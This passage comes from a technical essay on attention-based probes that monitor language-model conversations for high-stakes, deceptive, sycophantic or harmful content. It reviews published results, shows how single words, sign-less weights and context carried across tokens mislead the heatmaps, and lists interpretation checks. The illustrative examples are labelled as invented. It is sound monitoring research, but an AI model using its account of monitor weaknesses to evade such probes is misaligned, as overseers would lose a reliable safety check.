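McKenzie and colleagues credit the attention probe to earlier work by Kantamneni and colleagues. The research group EleutherAI describes a later version in *attention probes*. This version has several heads, each with its own weights and therefore its own heatmap. It also adds a learned multiple of the token's position to the raw attention score, which can raise a token's weight just because the token comes late in the text.

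Work on hallucination, in which a language model states something false, explicitly uses the terms of MIL. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) treats a response as a bag of tokens, assumes that only a few of them contain the error, and trains on the highest-scoring ones. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) instead computes a set of features for every token and keeps each feature's largest value across the tokens. One feature's value may come from the fifth token and another's from the fortieth, so the detector has no single weight per token to display.

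The standard MIL assumption, that a bag is positive if at least one instance in it is positive, suits the task of detecting a wrong date in a long answer. It is less suited to detecting high-stakes conversations, where McKenzie and colleagues found that the label often depends on the whole conversation.

### What the choice of pooling reveals

McKenzie and colleagues tested their probes on conversations very different from the training texts and reached a mean AUC above 0.91. The attention, softmax and mean probes did best, with small differences between them. The attention probe was ahead on the development data, and the softmax probe was slightly ahead on the test data.

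If equal weights do almost as well as learned ones, an attention probe's accuracy is not evidence that its weights identify the important words. The results on artificial digit bags led to the same conclusion.

The probes also miss many high-stakes texts at strict thresholds. When McKenzie and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1% of low-stakes texts, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model they used as a monitor caught 55%. They recommend probes as a first filter that takes little compute, with a threshold that allows many more false alarms. Many of the heatmaps a reviewer opens would then come from low-stakes conversations.

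*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared types of pooling on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the AUC of the logistic-regression probes on data that differed from the training data.

| Behaviour | Last token only | Mean | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception in role-play | 0.554 | 0.706 | 0.657 |
| High stakes | 0.686 | 0.774 | 0.755 |
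| Sycophancy about arithmetic | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.861 |

Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false claim. The replies in this dataset follow a template, and a sycophantic reply differs from a candid one mainly in the answer at the end. In one printed example, the attention probe put 0.38 of its weight on the token that repeated the user's wrong answer. Since we know where the replies differ, this is a small test of localisation, and the probe put substantial weight in the right place.

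The example doesn't show what information the probe used from that token. In 29% of the training examples without sycophancy, the user was right and the reply correctly agreed. A probe that had learned only to detect when a reply repeats the user would put its weight on the same token as one that had learned to recognise false agreement. Bajwa and Poesio say they did not check for this shortcut.

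EleutherAI's results were also mixed. A probe with one attention head was better than mean pooling on one group of datasets, but sometimes better and sometimes worse on another. EleutherAI found the attention patterns "sometimes illuminating" and gave the example of a probe for short biographies that attended to gender-related words. The heatmap would look the same whether the probe was predicting the person's gender, for which those are the right words, or using them as a shortcut to predict the person's profession.

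### When one token decides the verdict

A probe that depends on a few tokens can raise a false alarm because of a single word. McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes. When they removed the word "emergency", the probe classified the question as low-stakes.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried to prevent such errors in a system that Anthropic built to block dangerous requests about chemical, biological and similar weapons. Their probe gives a score after every token, so that the system can stop a response while the model is still writing it. During training, they averaged each token's score $z_t$ with those of the 15 tokens before it:

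$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=0}^{15} z_{t-i}$$

Suppose ordinary tokens score −1 and one stray token scores +10. A 16-token window that contains the stray token averages (10 − 15)/16 = −0.31, so the verdict stays negative. A window with eight ordinary tokens and eight that score +3 each averages +1.

A harmful exchange often begins harmlessly, so copying its label onto every token mislabels the beginning, much as copying a slide's label onto every patch mislabels the normal ones. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted the training loss at each position by a softmax of $\bar{z}_t$. Positions that the probe scores as harmless then get little weight, so a low score on a harmless opening adds little to the loss.

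The averaging and the weighting each lowered the share of attacks that succeeded, and using both lowered it most. But this softmax weights the training losses and is not used to compute a verdict, so a heatmap of its weights would not explain the monitor's verdict.

He, Sel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that such probes still react too strongly to technical terms in harmless conversations about biology. To require evidence from several places, they average the scores of the eight highest-scoring windows. For harmless exchanges, they add a training penalty if the scores of the suspicious windows vary widely. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method caught about 36% more harmful exchanges than strong earlier probes.

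However, the eight windows need not be independent. Windows start one token apart, so a single token belongs to 16 of them. If that token scores +20 and its neighbours score −1, all 16 windows average +0.31, including the top eight. Averaging eight windows therefore does not by itself stop one token from determining the verdict. The penalty on harmless exchanges may do much to prevent this.

The gain also depends on the task. On texts about high stakes in general, which averaged about 300 tokens instead of 3,000, the gain over Cunningham and colleagues' training method was at most 1.1 points, and the strongest other probe scored up to 1.4 points higher. Fewer false alarms over technical terms suggest that a probe relies less on keywords, but they don't show that the selected windows contain the harmful passage.

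Learned weights can also make a monitor worse. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) trained probes to detect unsafe responses, which made up between 2.0% and 12.2% of one dataset, depending on the language model. With 600 training examples, that is roughly 12 to 73 unsafe responses from which to learn both what is unsafe and which tokens to weight.

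Attention pooling scored well below mean pooling in this experiment. Giving the two classes equal weight in training helped a lot but did not close the gap, so class imbalance was probably only part of the cause. On one of the two datasets, attention pooling did worst on long responses.

This result applies to one combination of pooling and features, and is not evidence that attention probes generally fail when labels are unbalanced. To make a probe portable between language models, Bakker and Louizos had replaced each activation with its distances to a fixed set of example texts. On ordinary activations, attention and mean pooling performed about equally well.

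### The 2019 debate about text classifiers

Researchers in language processing argued about attention weights in 2019, when the usual text classifier was a small recurrent network with an attention layer on top. Jain and Wallace, in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights often agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as the effect of leaving the word out. They could also often find very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction.

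In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith set attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. High weights were a noisy sign of importance. Rankings that also used the gradient of the output with respect to each weight often identified the decisive items better.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that whether attention is an explanation depends on what one means by the word. They objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, without showing that a trained model could produce such weights. Among other tests, they proposed comparing learned attention weights with equal weights and checking how much the learned weights vary between random seeds. When they trained models to produce alternative weights, a second, simpler classifier did worse with those weights than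 with the original ones. They concluded that the earlier work had not ruled out attention as an explanation.

Jain and Wallace found that attention agreed much better with gradients when the encoder processed each word separately than when a recurrent network mixed the words first. This matters for probes because a language model mixes its tokens at every layer, whereas a pathology encoder processes patches separately.

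### Limits that follow from the formula

Because an attention probe is an ABMIL with a linear head, four limits of attention heatmaps carry over without any new experiment.

**Attention weights have no sign, so they don't show which way a token pushed the prediction.** McKenzie and colleagues give an example that their probe classified as low-stakes. The word "jammer" had the highest score of its own, towards high stakes, but "research" and "purposes" received the most attention, and their scores were towards low stakes. In another text, "money" and "launder" had both high attention and high scores. A heatmap of the weights would colour all four high-attention words the same.

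**The weights sum to one.** A harmless text still has a token with the highest weight, and all the weights depend on the length of the text. In a hypothetical text, ten harmful tokens score +4 each and the others score −1. Each harmful token's raw attention score is three units higher than the rest, which gives it about 20 times the weight of any other token.

| Other tokens | Share of weight on the harmful tokens | Score |
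|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.83 | +3.17 |
| 490 | 0.29 | +0.45 |
| 1,990 | 0.09 | −0.54 |

The harmful tokens rank first by weight in all three texts, but in the longest one they no longer determine the verdict.

**Evidence can be redundant.** If a user makes a threat and the model's response repeats it, either passage alone may be enough for a positive verdict. Removing the one with the higher weight may then have little effect on the verdict.

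**Token weights cannot mark text that is missing.** Suppose every harmless training conversation began with the same standard instruction and no harmful one did. A probe could learn to flag conversations that lack this instruction, but the weight would have to fall on some other token. Attention similarly highlighted tumour in the pathology model that relied on the absence of a blue square.

### A token's activation contains earlier text

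A typical pathology encoder computes a patch's vector from that patch alone. A language model computes a token's activation from the token and everything before it. With $x_k$ for patch or token $k$ and $g$ for the network, the difference is

$$\text{patch: } \mathbf{h}_k = g(x_k) \qquad\qquad \text{token: } \mathbf{h}_k = g(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_k)$$

In ABMIL, a high weight on a patch of fat means that much of the slide vector came from fat. But a high weight on the word "it" in a language model may mean that the probe drew heavily on whatever the model had stored at that position, which could be the meaning of the previous sentence. TransMIL has a similar problem because its patches also exchange information, though they can do so in every direction, while a token in the usual kind of language model receives nothing from later text.

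Bajwa and Poesio used a test set that shows how much an activation can contain. In one of its pairs, a sales assistant assures a customer with a cotton allergy that a T-shirt is made of polyester. The customer's question and the assistant's answer are the same in both versions. Only the opening instructions differ, and they determine whether the shirt contains cotton, which would make the answer a lie.

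The probes received activations only from the answer. The attention probe still separated honest from deceptive versions with an AUC of 0.989, although the set has only 54 examples. Since the answers match word for word, their activations must differ because of the earlier instructions. A heatmap of this probe could highlight "polyester" but not the sentence about cotton that makes the answer a lie, because the probe gives no weight to tokens outside the answer.

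There are therefore two ways to remove a token, and they test different things. The first is to drop its activation from the pool and rescale the other weights, leaving every other activation unchanged. This is the same operation as removing a patch from ABMIL, so the same deletion formula gives the exact change in score. The change shows how much the probe uses the activation stored at that position.

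The other way is to delete the words from the text and run the language model again. The deletion can change every later activation, along with its weight and score, so no short formula predicts the outcome. The rerun shows how much the verdict depends on the words themselves. The two methods give the same answer for ABMIL with a separate encoder, but they can give opposite answers for a probe.

The test with the word "emergency" was of the second kind. It shows that the verdict depended on the word being in the text, but not that the word's own activation had a high weight.

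### A transcript with its top weight on a full stop

Suppose a probe checks for threats to other people, and a user writes: "Lovely weather today. I cut the brakes on his car. What should I cook tonight?" The probe has no bias and gives these values, where the score of a group of tokens is their weighted average:

| Tokens | Weight | Own score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 0.10 | −2 | −0.20 |
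| "I cut the brakes on his car" | 0.20 | +2 | +0.40 |
| Full stop after "car" | 0.55 | +4 | +2.20 |
| Final question | 0.15 | −1 | −0.15 |

The total is 2.25, which corresponds to a probability of 0.90. The seven words about the brakes have an average weight of about 0.03, and the full stop has 19 times that average. A reader who treats the tokens like patches would conclude that the probe reacts to punctuation.

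The next table lists five changes that test that conclusion. The results of the first three follow from the values above. The last two require new runs of the language model, and their results are invented but possible.

| Change | Score | Probability of "threat" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 0.90 |
| Drop the full stop from the pool | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Drop the seven words from the pool | 2.31 | 0.91 |
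| Drop both from the pool | −1.40 | 0.20 |
| Delete the full stop from the text and rerun | 1.33 | 0.79 |
| Replace the words with "I washed the windows on his car" and rerun | −1.50 | 0.18 |

Removing the activations of the words about the brakes from the pool raises the score slightly, which makes those words seem irrelevant. But rewriting them has the largest effect in the table, because the language model had already carried their meaning forward to the activation at the full stop, where the probe read it.

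Deleting the full stop from the text changes much less than dropping it from the pool. In this example, the final question directly follows "car" after the deletion, and its tokens store some of the meaning that the full stop had stored. Their weight rises to 0.50 and their own score to +2. The first sentence and the words about the brakes come before the full stop, so their activations and own scores don't change.

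In the sentence about washing windows, the same full stop has a weight of 0.25 and a score of −1, so the probe does not score every full stop in this position as a threat. The high weight correctly marked where the probe detected its evidence, but earlier words in the sentence produced that evidence.

The numbers above are invented, but the position just after an important word does seem informative. In the sycophancy data, a probe that used only the last token of the reply got the best result on the arithmetic questions (an AUC of 0.879). Bajwa and Poesio think last-token probes do well on these replies because the last token is close to the answer word.

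### Findings that need fresh evidence on text

The algebra carries over from pathology to language-model monitors, but the measured results don't. ABMIL's attention often covers large metastases well, but that is no basis for estimating how often a probe's attention covers a threat. The rankings from patch flipping don't carry over either, because they depended on the task and architecture even when all the data were slides.

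A brief search found no published test that compares an attention probe's weights with passages people have marked, or that systematically removes the highest-weighted tokens and measures how the verdict changes. The published evidence on the weights is mostly single examples, such as the one with "jammer".

The closest thing to such a test uses a different kind of score. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) describes a method for reducing toxic output that includes a small classifier, trained on only 64 sentences and applied to every token. The paper compared the token scores with human markings on 2,000 online posts. Within toxic posts, the marked tokens ranked well above chance.

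Ranking tokens within toxic posts is sensible, because a classifier that only recognised toxic posts as a whole would score at chance. The result suggests that activations contain enough information to locate toxic words. But these are the tokens' own scores, like $s_k$, and a probe's attention weights might do much better or worse. Toxic words are also an easy case, since an insult is often offensive wherever it appears.

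*LLM Safety From Within* (2026) also obtains token scores without attention. It trains a classifier on the average of a response's activations, then applies the same classifier to each token, much like single-patch prediction. If the classifier has a hidden layer, the token scores need not average to the response's score. Single tokens may also differ from the averages the classifier was trained on.

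Two other studies found that high token scores often fall on unexpected words. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026), the tokens that contributed most to a probe's prediction of a relation were only weakly related to the words most typical of that relation, with average rank correlations between 0.095 and 0.115. The probe may have relied on the wrong words, or it may have used the right information from other positions, and the correlation doesn't show which.

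Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained probes for 55 kinds of harm and listed the words with the highest scores. Some were clearly relevant, such as "terrorism" for weapons, but others were ordinary words such as "say", "stopped" and "the". "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman" were near the top for both weapons and data theft, which suggests that many of the words came from a few news-like passages. The probes may have learned shortcuts, since each was trained on only ten harmful prompts, or the model's representations of ordinary words may include information about the passage's subject. Shah and colleagues advise checking such results by hand.

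Their heatmaps also rescale the scores in each prompt to run from 0 to 1, so a harmless prompt always has a bright red word, just as a tumour-free slide has a bright red region after linear rescaling.

### Checks for a reader of token weights

The easiest checks need only the activations the probe has already used, while the later ones require new runs of the language model or new data.

1. Print the raw weights and the number of tokens. EleutherAI measures how evenly the weights are spread by dividing their entropy, $-\sum_k a_k \log a_k$, by $\log K$, its value for equal weights. A result near 1 usually means that the probe is close to taking a plain average and the heatmap has little to show. But the ratio can hide a dominant token. With 100 tokens, one weight of 0.4 and an even split of the rest, it is still 0.74, so the largest weight should be printed too.

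2. Multiply each weight by the token's own score to see whether the token counted for or against the verdict. If several training runs vote on the verdict, average their contributions instead of multiplying the average weight by the average score, which can give a different result.

3. Drop the highest-weighted tokens from the pool and recompute the score, then do the same with equally many random tokens. If the two changes are about the same size, the ranking has not identified anything special. A large change shows that the probe used those activations, but not which words gave them their content.

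4. Rewrite the passage and run the language model again. Replacing a sentence with a harmless one of similar length is better than cutting it, because a gap may produce text unlike anything in the probe's training data. The search should start at the highlighted token and work backwards, since later text can't have affected its activation. It should include any instructions that the probe does not pool.

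Testing 150 earlier sentences one at a time takes 150 runs. If one sentence alone is responsible, replacing half of the remaining candidates each time finds it in about eight runs. This shortcut can fail if the same evidence appears twice, because replacing only one copy may leave the verdict unchanged.

5. Compare the probe with a mean-pooling probe and with copies of itself trained from other random seeds. If mean pooling is equally accurate, the monitor may not need selective weights at all. If equally accurate copies highlight different tokens, as happened with the artificial bags of Haab and colleagues, no single copy's heatmap is a reliable guide to what makes an exchange harmful.

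6. Test pairs of texts that separate words from meaning. He and colleagues used harmless prompts full of biological terms, which can expose a dependence on keywords. Pairs with the same answer and different instructions, as in the T-shirt example, test whether the probe responds to context. To look for a missing cue, add whatever the harmless training texts have in common to a flagged text and see whether the verdict changes.

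7. Compare the weights with passages that people have marked, but allow for information that has moved. In the brake example, only 0.20 of the weight falls on the seven incriminating words, while 0.75 falls on the sentence including its full stop. A strict comparison would count the full stop as an error. Scoring whole sentences would avoid this, though it would still miss cases where the meaning has moved into the next sentence. For a lie that depends on earlier instructions, annotators would have to mark the instructions as well as the answer.
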